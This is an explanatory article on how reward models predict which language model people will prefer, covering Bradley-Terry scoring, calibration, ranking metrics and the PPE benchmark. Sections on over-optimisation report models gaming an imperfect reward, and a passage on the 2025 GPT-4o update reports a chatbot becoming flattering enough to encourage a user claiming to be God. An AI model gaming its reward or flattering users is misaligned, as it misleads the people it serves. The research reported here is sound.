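# Using reward models to predict which language model will answer a prompt better

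## How a reward model predicts which answer will win

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt (the request a person types to a chatbot) and one answer to it, and returns a number that is higher for answers people are more likely to prefer. Developers fit the program to records of people choosing between two answers, and first used it to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more common. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT's release.

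When two language models answer the same prompt, a reward model's scores for the answers can also be used to predict which one a person would pick. Predictions over enough prompts can be combined to predict which language model people will prefer overall. Developers can use these predictions to choose among candidate versions of a model without waiting for thousands of people to vote. Leaderboard operators can place a new model on the day it comes out, as the public voting site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) now does. A router, a program that sends each prompt to one of several language models, has to pick a model before that model has answered.

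### Where the votes come from

A vote is one person's choice between two answers to the same prompt. Companies that train language models get most of their votes from paid annotators, who often rate their preference on a scale instead of just picking a winner. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at the AI company Anthropic, that has no midpoint and so allows no ties. Before training, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. Meta kept it for Llama 2, its 2023 language model, by training the reward model to score two answers further apart when annotators had seen a larger difference in quality. Meta dropped this for Llama 3 because the gains shrank at larger scale.

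Arena gets its votes from the public. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible do not count toward the rankings. Almost the only guidance for voters in Arena's *How It Works* is to choose the answer that "best fits your needs". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for comparisons instead of scores because so many different people could hardly share one grading standard.

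There is some evidence that this was a good choice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. A reward model that learns only from people's choices between answers should therefore be mostly unaffected by their becoming harder to please.

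Single votes are still noisy. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students blindly re-judge samples of votes from two match-ups, spending three to five minutes fact-checking each one. The students agreed with the original voter 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Most of the disagreement between students came from prompts with no single right answer. The extra disagreement with the original voters came mostly from voters who had made mistakes or missed factual errors.

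This limits how accurate any forecast can be. A reward model that picks the winner of 75% of votes does about as well as a careful human. Those two match-ups were lopsided, with GPT-4-Turbo against much weaker models, so the limit is presumably lower for evenly matched models. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the limit at 60% to 70% for some older collections of preferences, again because the annotators disagreed with each other.

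### From votes to scores

To train a reward model, a developer starts with a pretrained language model. This model converts text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next word. The developer adds a small layer, the "head", that takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and answer and computes a single number, r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer.

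At first this number means nothing. It gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Give each item a positive strength p, and the chance that item 1 beats item 2 is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Now write each strength as e raised to the power of a score, which lets scores run from minus infinity to plus infinity, and the formula becomes:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

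The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability close to 1.

Suppose two answers to a prompt score 2.1 and 1.3. The difference is 0.8, so the first answer's predicted win probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69. This means it should win about 69% of votes against the second. With a difference of 2, it would be 88%.

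To get scores that behave this way, the developer shows the model a great many votes and penalises it for each one by

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the answer the person chose and y⁻ the one the person turned down. In the example the penalty is 0.37 if the voter picks the first answer and 1.17 if the voter picks the second. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights to bring the average penalty down. How hard one vote pushes the two scores apart depends on how surprising it was: the push equals one minus the probability that the model had given to the actual winner. An expected win in the example pushes with a force of 0.31, an upset with 0.69, and a vote that the model had already put at 99% hardly moves anything.

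Votes for the lower-scored answer also keep the scores from drifting apart indefinitely. If 69 people in 100 prefer the first answer, the average penalty is lowest at a gap of 0.8. A wider gap would raise the total penalty on the 31 dissenting votes by more than it lowered the total on the other 69. This is why one can read the output as a probability. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the votes only once, because a model trained on them repeatedly starts to memorise them.

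### What a score leaves open

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Take any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt alone and add it to every score for that prompt:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding 5 to both scores in the example makes them 7.1 and 6.3, and the prediction is still 69%. One could add 12 to every score on a prompt about cats and subtract 40 from every score on a prompt about tax without changing any prediction or penalty. The votes therefore give no basis for choosing between these versions of the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that nobody should read the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

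Scores compare answers to the same prompt and may not be comparable across prompts. An answer that scores −0.4 should win 82% of votes if its rival scores −1.9, because the gap is 1.5. It can therefore be more likely to win than an answer that scores 2.1 on a different prompt, whose chance depends on its own rival's score.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that when several reward models are combined, the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless if each model has its own c(x). The paper adds a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which keeps each pair of scores centered near zero. Anyone comparing language models can avoid the problem more easily by giving them the same prompts and subtracting scores only within a prompt. Comparing one model's average score on one batch of prompts with another model's average on a different batch would mix differences in answer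 quality with differences in the prompts' constants.

In practice the constants seem to carry some information about which prompts have good answers. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had six open reward models each pick the best 30% from a pool of 1,512 answers to 378 prompts. People had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The picks averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random picks. The researchers then subtracted from each score the reward model's average score on a separate batch of answers to the same prompt. This doesn't change how answers to the same prompt rank against each other, but the average rating of the picks fell by 0.07 to 0.33, evidently because the subtraction removed the information about prompts.

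Still, the Bradley-Terry loss does not train a reward model to encode that information, and a test that compares answers only within prompts cannot detect whether the model has it. In a further experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models that differed only in the loss. The version best at ordering answers within a prompt (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%) picked a set rated 0.118 points lower than the set picked by the version that had also learned each prompt's average rating.

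### From answers to language models

A reward model scores text. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) stress in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that the score does not take into account which language model wrote the text. Predicting anything about language models takes a further step, which depends on the task.

The narrowest task is to predict one vote once both answers exist. Score the two answers, subtract, apply σ, and the forecast is ready.

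A broader task is to predict a win rate, the share of comparisons over a set of prompts that one language model wins against another. Both models answer the same prompts, and the forecaster turns each pair of scores into a probability and averages the results. With three prompts and probabilities of 0.69, 0.82 and 0.40, the predicted win rate is 64%. Simply counting how often one model's answer scores higher can give the wrong rate. Suppose model A would win 60% of votes on every prompt, and the reward model's scores imply exactly that probability. Model A's answer then scores higher every time, so counting gives a win rate of 100%, while averaging the probabilities gives the correct 60%.

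Comparisons among more than two language models yield a ranking. Arena produces its ranking by applying the Bradley-Terry formula again, but with a score for each language model, called its Arena score, instead of a score for each answer. A reward model can rank language models well even if its forecasts of single votes are not very accurate, because errors in both directions cancel out over thousands of prompts. A consistent bias does not cancel out, however. If a reward model overrates long answers, it will consistently overrate the wordier language model, and more prompts will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

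To predict the winner before any answer exists, a forecaster has to work from the prompt and what is known about how each model tends to answer. Hasanaliyev and colleagues predict the expected reward, which is the average score a model's answers to one prompt would get if it answered many times. Every expected reward includes the constant c(x), which can take any value in theory, so they acknowledge that there was no guarantee in principle that anyone could learn to predict expected rewards. The difference between two models' expected rewards on the same prompt is safer to predict because the constant cancels again.

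The obvious way to check these forecasts is against human votes, but votes are noisy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, use both votes and verified correctness, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, for example by running its code against tests. They assume that an expert would always prefer the right answer. That is reasonable for code, but the public on Arena sometimes votes for an answer with a factual error it has not noticed, so a reward model could do well on votes and badly on correctness, or the reverse.

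Researchers can also judge a router by the reward model's own scores. Hasanaliyev and colleagues count their router as successful when it sends a prompt to the language model whose answers the same reward model would have scored highest on average. This test is easy to run and fairly measures whether the scores can be predicted, but it gives no evidence that people would agree with them.

### Measuring a forecast

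Pairwise accuracy is the share of votes in which the higher-scored answer is the one the person chose. If two of ten votes are ties and the higher-scored answer won six of the other eight, the accuracy is 75%. Random guessing would average 50%. Frick and colleagues leave out ties, as is usual. The measure is easy to interpret but crude, because it treats a predicted 51% chance of winning the same as a predicted 99% chance.

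Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. If voters rank four models A, B, C, D and the reward model ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is swapped, so Kendall's version of the measure is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's version, which is based on how many places each model has moved, gives 0.8 for the same lists, so it helps to check which one a study reports. Neither version accounts for margins, so swapping two neighbours that voters can barely tell apart lowers the score as much as swapping two neighbours with a wide gap between them.

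Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a reward model gives its predicted winner a 70% chance in each of 100 votes, about 70 of those predictions should come true. If only 58 do, the model is overconfident. Researchers summarize calibration in a single figure by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gaps between predicted and observed rates, with larger bins counting for more. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes this measure as the expected calibration error. Suppose the same model also gave its predicted winner a 55% chance in each of another 300 votes, and 55% of those predictions came true. The gap is 12 points for the first 100 votes and zero for the other 300, so the average over all 400 is 3 points.

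A reward model can be accurate but poorly calibrated. Doubling all its scores would leave every predicted winner the same but raise the 69% in the earlier example to 83%. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that accuracy and calibration tend to go together in reward models, though not perfectly.

They also use a weather example to show how a good overall calibration figure can mislead. A forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day, but it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other. If there are equal numbers of each, it rains on 30% of all the days, so the forecasts look perfect overall. A reward model could likewise score one language model too high and another too low while its overall calibration looks fine. Such errors are especially harmful when ranking models because they distort the comparison between them.

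### Reward models and LLM judges

Another automatic way to compare two answers is to use an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to say which answer is better. This doesn't require collecting votes or training a model. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt that tells the model to be impartial, ignore the order and length of the answers, give a short explanation, and end with a letter for A, B or a tie. When Chiang and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a judge, it agreed with Arena's voters 75.6% of the time in both match-ups. In each match-up, one of the graduate students agreed with the voters more often than GPT-4 did, and the other less often.

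Some writers call these judges "generative reward models", but they work differently from the reward models described here. A judge reads both answers at once and returns a verdict on the pair, while a reward model reads one answer and returns a score that can be stored and reused. To compare 20 answers to one prompt, a reward model needs 20 scores, while a judge that takes every pair needs 190 verdicts. A judge's verdicts can also form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, or depend on which answer came first. Neither can happen with a reward model's scores. But a judge can be given new criteria by rewriting its prompt, while a reward model would need new votes.

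Lambert finds that LLM judges tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on tests designed for reward models. Arena reports that its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges built on Gemini 3 and GPT-5. However, that model had an advantage because it was trained on millions of Arena votes.

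## Early tests: predicted and actual preference in summaries and dialogue

Reward models were first used in training, so early tests checked whether training a language model toward higher scores produced answers that people preferred. Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each trained language models against a reward model and asked people to judge the answers. Their findings also matter for comparing language models, since RLHF is now a regular part of how developers train them, as Lambert notes.

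### Summaries trained for a higher score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on paid labelers' choices between short summaries of Reddit posts. They then used reinforcement learning to train summarizers to score well on it, and tested how far they could take this training before the scores stopped predicting which summaries people preferred.

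To vary the pressure, they subtracted a penalty from each score:

reward = r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the summariser in training writes summary y for post x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the original summariser. The penalty on a summary grows as training makes that summary more likely, and a smaller λ weakens the penalty, so the summariser can move further from the original. The average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the trained summariser's own output is the KL divergence, which measures how far it has moved. If nothing has changed, the KL is zero. At a KL of 4, a typical summary has become e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as before. In these experiments a λ of 0.10 led to a KL of 3.8, and a λ of 0.05 led to a KL of 19.

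Labelers compared each summariser's output with the summaries that the Reddit posters had written themselves, which gave an actual win rate to check against the reward model's prediction. With light training, people liked the summaries better, as predicted. With more training, the actual win rate fell below the prediction, and eventually people liked higher-scoring summaries less. According to OpenAI's blog post on the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the best summaries scored about as high as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. Beyond that point, the reward model had few training examples.

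The project's two final summarisers had KLs of 14 and 18. At a KL of 250, the summaries were long and strange but still conveyed the gist of the original post. In the blog post's example of too much training, a 28-year-old asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics, and the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

This is over-optimisation, in which training against an imperfect measure first improves what people care about and then makes it worse. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised summariser gets higher scores even on posts it has never seen, so a developer who checks only those scores will miss the problem.

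Individual labelers' preferences became harder to predict well before the summaries became strange. The larger reward model agreed with labelers 69.7% of the time when both summaries in a pair came from a summariser trained only to imitate human-written ones, but 62.3% of the time when both came from the final summariser of the same size, which had been trained against that reward model. The labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%, so most of the drop probably occurred because the paired summaries were closer in quality. A fall in pairwise accuracy is therefore not enough to show over-optimisation, and a predicted win rate that keeps rising when the actual one doesn't is a clearer sign.

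### Calibration in dialogue

Two years later, Anthropic ran similar tests on chatbots. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations and chose between two answers at each turn. The researchers grouped held-out choices by the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers, then checked how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scored one. If the reward model is calibrated, this share should be σ(gap), or 73% for a gap of 1.

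Reward models trained only on votes about helpfulness followed the curve very closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness votes were slightly underconfident: the answers they scored higher won a little more often than predicted. A reward model can therefore give good probabilities, as well as predict which answer people will prefer, on answers like those in its training data.

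When Bai and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both answers scored above some threshold, pairwise accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest that good answers are harder to tell apart, that the training data contain few of them, and that two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. The last of these would lower accuracy even if calibration were perfect, because an answer that scores 0.2 higher than another should be preferred only 55% of the time. The lack of training data is more worrying, and Bai and colleagues attribute the poorer calibration they saw at high scores to it. Their final reward model correctly predicted 74% of votes on answers from their earliest chatbot, 70% on answers that an earlier reward model had selected as the best of several (usually 16), and 67% on answers from chatbots trained by reinforcement learning.

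The reward model also made some confident mistakes. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it chose the better answer 86% of the time, but it scored a few fluent, misleading answers far above honest admissions of ignorance. In the worst case, the answer it scored higher explained American presidential elections and gave the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538). Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, so it differed from the chatbot text in the training data.

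Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimisation without collecting more votes. They split their existing votes in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a chatbot against one model and scored its answers with both. The two models' scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not conclusive, because two reward models trained on similar votes may make the same mistakes.

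The researchers also had crowdworkers chat with pairs of chatbot snapshots saved at different stages of training, and converted their votes into Elo ratings. A gap of 1 in reward model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so the predictions could be compared with the votes on the same scale. The chatbot improved, but by significantly less than the reward model predicted.

The reward model caused only part of this excess. The predictions came from single answers added to other models' conversations, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests the two snapshots wrote all of the chatbot's turns. When the researchers scored the conversations that the crowdworkers had seen, a large part of the excess disappeared. Long chains of comparisons may also have contributed. If snapshot A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, the scores imply that A leads C by 4 and should win 98% of votes, but people may not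 be that unanimous. The rest came from the reward model overrating the trained chatbot's answers. Scoring the same conversations that voters will read avoids the first error.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes a great many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of answers and always labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They collected 100,000 of these labelled pairs, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

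They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This needs no training, and its KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, the average gold score followed these curves:

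Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they wear off. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

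The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). Take invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, and suppose that the proxy score simply equals d. (In the experiments it rose roughly in proportion to d, though not exactly.)

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

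The gold score is highest when the proxy is used to choose among 147 answers. Choosing among 60,000 gives a gold score barely higher than choosing among four, though the proxy score is almost four times as high. If the last two rows were rival language models whose scores on a prompt equaled these averages, the third row's proxy score would be 1.16 higher than the second's, which predicts a 76% chance of winning. The gold scores predict only 42%.

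The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, also invented, the peak is at d = 7.4, or a KL of about 55, with a gold score of 1.48. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve answers and to make them worse. KL can therefore show how far optimization has progressed within one method, but it is a poor way to compare methods.

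Larger proxies had a smaller β in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so the gold score took longer to decline. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

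These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers, with a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred answers, it picked a sentence about tornadoes with a gold score of −0.34, and from 30,000, it picked one about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The experiment shows how well one reward model can stand in for another, and people might disagree with both.

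### What this means for comparing language models

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus random error. Selecting high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If both follow a bell curve, Gao and colleagues show that the expected share of the gain that is real equals

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If quality has a variance of 3 and error has a variance of 1, three quarters of any gain in score is real. More optimisation would still improve the answers, so this kind of error cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers so unlike the training data that their scores no longer reflect quality. For example, if no answer in the training data was too long, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better.

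Random error alone can mislead a comparison between two language models. Suppose a developer tunes model A against the reward model and raises its average score from 0 to 2, of which 1.5 is real. Model B has had no such tuning, so the reward model's errors on its answers average out, and its score of 1.8 is all real. The reward model gives A a 55% chance of winning a vote, but people would choose A only about 43% of the time. The ranking is wrong because only A was tuned toward answers that the reward model overrates. This can happen even while both models are improving.

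Much of this inflation should cancel out if both models were tuned the same way. Gao and colleagues tested language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The larger model gained less from tuning but was no more prone to over-optimisation. Reward models should therefore be safer for comparing similarly trained versions of one model than for comparing products from different companies, whose tuning an outsider may know little about.

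Switching to another reward model solves the problem only if its errors are different. A reward model trained on similar votes, or built from the same language model, may overrate A for the same reasons. Gao and colleagues list such correlated errors among the reasons their results might not hold for real votes.

Collecting new votes on the tuned model's answers is a better remedy. Anthropic tested this by training two chatbots on equal numbers of comparisons. The first used only votes on answers from the earliest chatbot, while the second used a third as many of those and took the rest from votes on answers by later, better chatbots. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score, assuming α and β stay the same. Going from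 one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The new votes would not reduce the part of the gap that comes from random error.

### Newer reward models

Over-optimisation still occurs, although reward models have grown much larger since these experiments. It also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), where developers train a language model directly on votes, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern of decline in DPO at high KL.

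Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 1,000 prompts from Arena. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given number of votes can support, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to express as a clean formula. Their answer is that the gain in gold score can be no more than roughly

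s √(2 min{K, log(pM)})

where s is the standard deviation of gold scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of votes, and p is the share of all possible answers that would suit a given prompt. The logarithm comes from a fact about bell curves: the best of N random draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. M votes can cover at most 2M answers, so they can only help to find the best of that many.

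If pM is 10,000, its natural logarithm is 9.2, so raising the KL above about 9 cannot increase the largest possible gain. With a hundred times as many votes, the useful KL rises to about 14, but the largest possible gain rises by only 22%. In the experiments, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold scores. If a language model's KL exceeds the useful level for the number of votes, the extra points it earns on the proxy are likely to be inflation.

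A reward model that is better at judging existing answers may not be better for training a language model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies LLM judges used to train other models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict did better on fixed sets of answers than judges that gave only a verdict, but they usually did worse when used to train a language model. Making the judge larger improved the trained model, even when the judge was already the bigger of the two. As in the study by Aouad and colleagues, the final standard was a learned reward model, not people.

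Human votes on newer language models also provide some evidence. *CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates predicted by reward models with those implied by Arena scores and found that the reward models overvalued some language models. Such a mismatch could come from tuning or from a bias toward a particular style.

Even a perfect forecast of people's choices can mislead a developer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, with a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, this signal outweighed the others in training, and the chatbot became so flattering that it encouraged a user who claimed to be God. Expert testers had said the new version felt off, but it did well on OpenAI's benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it to the old one.

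## Sixteen thousand human votes between twenty models

The early tests mostly followed a single chatbot through training. Frick and colleagues collected 16,038 Arena votes to test how well reward models predict preferences between chatbots from different companies. Each vote was between answers from two of twenty language models. These votes form half of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The other half uses answers that a program has checked for correctness. Developers still test new reward models on the votes, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

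### The votes

The twenty models include GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as well as small open models such as Llama-3-8B. Frick and colleagues favoured popular, high-scoring models that had gone through RLHF, because they expected answers from such models to be harder to judge. They drew 50,000 votes in which each model appeared about equally often, removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and randomly sampled 16,038 of the remaining votes. About 55% of the prompts are in English, 11% in Chinese and 11% in Russian.

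The paper reports 6,120 voters for this set, or about 2.6 votes each. However, it reports the same number of voters for a later set of 12,190 votes, with an average of 1.99 votes per person. That average matches the later set, so the voter count for the first set may be a mistake.

Twenty models make 190 pairs, so the average pair has only about 84 votes, while each model takes part in about 1,600. If two models were equally good, chance alone would typically move their win rate over 84 votes 5 or 6 percentage points away from 50%. Chance would typically move a model's win rate over all its opponents by little more than one point. The human results are therefore unreliable for any particular pair of models but fairly reliable for each model overall.

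### From scores to a ranking

In each vote, the reward model picks the answer it scores higher. These picks give its pairwise accuracy, and they can also be counted as votes. For example, GPT-4o's predicted win rate against Claude 3 Opus is the share of votes between the two in which the reward model picks GPT-4o's answer. Doing this for every pair fills a 20-by-20 grid, the win-rate matrix, in which each row holds one model's win rates against the other nineteen. Frick and colleagues compare each row with the model's actual win rates by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when plotting one set of numbers against the other gives a rising straight line. If a model's actual win rates against three opponents are 65%, 55% and 50%, and the predicted ones are 80%, 60% and 50%, the correlation is 1, because every predicted distance from 50% is exactly twice the actual one. The correlation therefore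 doesn't penalize the exaggeration that comes from counting picks instead of averaging probabilities.

The reward model's picks also give a ranking of all twenty models, which the researchers compare with the voters' ranking using Spearman's and Kendall's correlations. A Kendall correlation of 0.84 means that 175 of the 190 pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and 15 are reversed.

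### Accuracy and ranking can come apart

The table shows five of the thirteen reward models tested on the votes, along with a rule that always picks the longer answer. "Rank correlation" is Spearman's, and the last column is calculated from Kendall's.

| Predictor | Pairwise accuracy | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the voters' order (of 190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 173 |
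| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 163 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.65 | 144 |
| Always the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 | 123 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 160 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 175 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy of the thirteen reward models and the highest rank correlation. It orders only two more pairs of models the way human voters do than Athene-RM-70B does, which is too small a difference to mean much. But its accuracy is ten points lower, which is far too large a gap to be chance, since the standard error of each accuracy would be about half a point with 10,000 decisive votes.

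This could happen with a forecaster who never reads the answers but knows which of the two language models is better overall. If the better model wins 58% of decisive votes on average, the forecaster can get 58% of votes right and rank the models perfectly by always picking that model. But the forecaster can't tell when the weaker model has written the better answer. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B may have a milder version of this problem, with scores that reflect the general quality of a model's writing but carry little information about what a particular voter wanted.

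The longer-answer rule correctly predicts about 60% of decisive votes, which makes it more accurate on single votes than five of the thirteen reward models. But its mistakes consistently favour wordy language models, so they add up across votes instead of cancelling out. All thirteen reward models rank the language models better than the rule does.

A developer could not detect this from the margins of error alone. For each predictor, Frick and colleagues also report the share of model pairs that it separates clearly, meaning that the margins of error around the two models' results do not overlap. The longer-answer rule separates 76% of pairs, about as many as the reward model InternLM2-20B-Reward (75%) and more than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (69%).

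The researchers also tried LLM judges on the same votes. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 67.7% and a rank correlation of 0.96, both slightly better than Athene-RM-70B's. Its lead was larger on math prompts, where its accuracy was 72.6% and Athene-RM-70B's was 68.6%. The wording of a judge's instructions affected the ranking of models more than it affected accuracy on single votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an accuracy of 67.3% with instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 65.3% with those from AlpacaEval, but its rank correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.85, and the number of model pairs it put in the right order fell from 179 to 163.

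### When the shorter answer wins

Many reward models do badly on votes that the shorter answer won. Starling-RM-34B's accuracy falls from 62.9% overall to 39% on these votes, well below guessing, and Athene-RM-70B's falls from 66.6% to 56%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's rises from 59.3% to 63%, the best result of any predictor on these votes.

This subset is an unfair test of whether the first two are biased toward long answers, because Frick and colleagues selected its votes by their outcome, keeping only those in which people preferred the shorter answer. Suppose that people prefer the longer of two answers 60% of the time and nothing else helps to predict their choice. The best possible forecaster would always pick the longer answer, and would get every vote in this subset wrong. Any predictor that makes sensible use of length loses accuracy here for the same reason.

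Among these votes, the shorter answer always wins, so models that write short answers rank highest. The longer-answer rule's ranking has a correlation of −0.99 with the voters' ranking on this subset, even though the two are positively correlated over all the votes.

A fairer question is whether a reward model picks the longer answer more often than people do. The published figures are enough for a rough estimate, taking the shorter answer to have won 40% of decisive votes. For Starling-RM-34B to be right 62.9% of the time overall and 39% of the time when the shorter answer won, it must be right about 79% of the time when the longer answer won. It therefore picks the longer answer in 79% of the second group and in 61% of the first:

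0.6 × 79% + 0.4 × 61% ≈ 72%

That is clearly more than the 60% for people. The same calculation gives about 62% for Athene-RM-70B, close to the human rate, so its drop on the subset is not evidence that it favours long answers too often. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward picks the longer answer only about half the time. This raises its accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer but lowers it on the rest, where it is about 57%.

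### Easy prompts

Several reward models rank the language models much worse on easy prompts than on hard ones, though their accuracy on single votes hardly changes.

| Predictor | Accuracy, hard prompts | Accuracy, easy prompts | Rank correlation, hard prompts | Rank correlation, easy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.4% | 66.9% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.6% | 60.4% | 0.89 | 0.57 |
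| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.8% | 61.8% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Starling-RM-7B-Alpha | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Always the longer answer | 59.7% | 59.2% | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The last row suggests a reason. On hard prompts, people tend to prefer the language models that write longer answers, so a reward model that overrates length makes errors that push the ranking in roughly the right direction. On easy prompts, people choose the longer answer just as often, but models that write longer answers are hardly more popular than others, so the same errors make the ranking worse.

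This fits Starling-RM-7B-Alpha, Starling-RM-34B and Eurus-RM-7B, the three reward models that did worst when the shorter answer won. All three lose at least 0.2 in rank correlation between hard and easy prompts. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, which its developers trained on data meant to remove biases of this kind, also falls from 0.80 to 0.55. That model does not seem to rely heavily on length, since it still gets 54% of votes right when the shorter answer wins.

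On easy prompts, Athene-RM-70B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B both reach 0.92 and one LLM judge reaches 0.95, so the voters' ranking on these prompts is not too noisy to predict.

The language of the prompt makes little difference to accuracy. Athene-RM-70B correctly predicts 65.5% of votes on English prompts and 67.9% on prompts in other languages.

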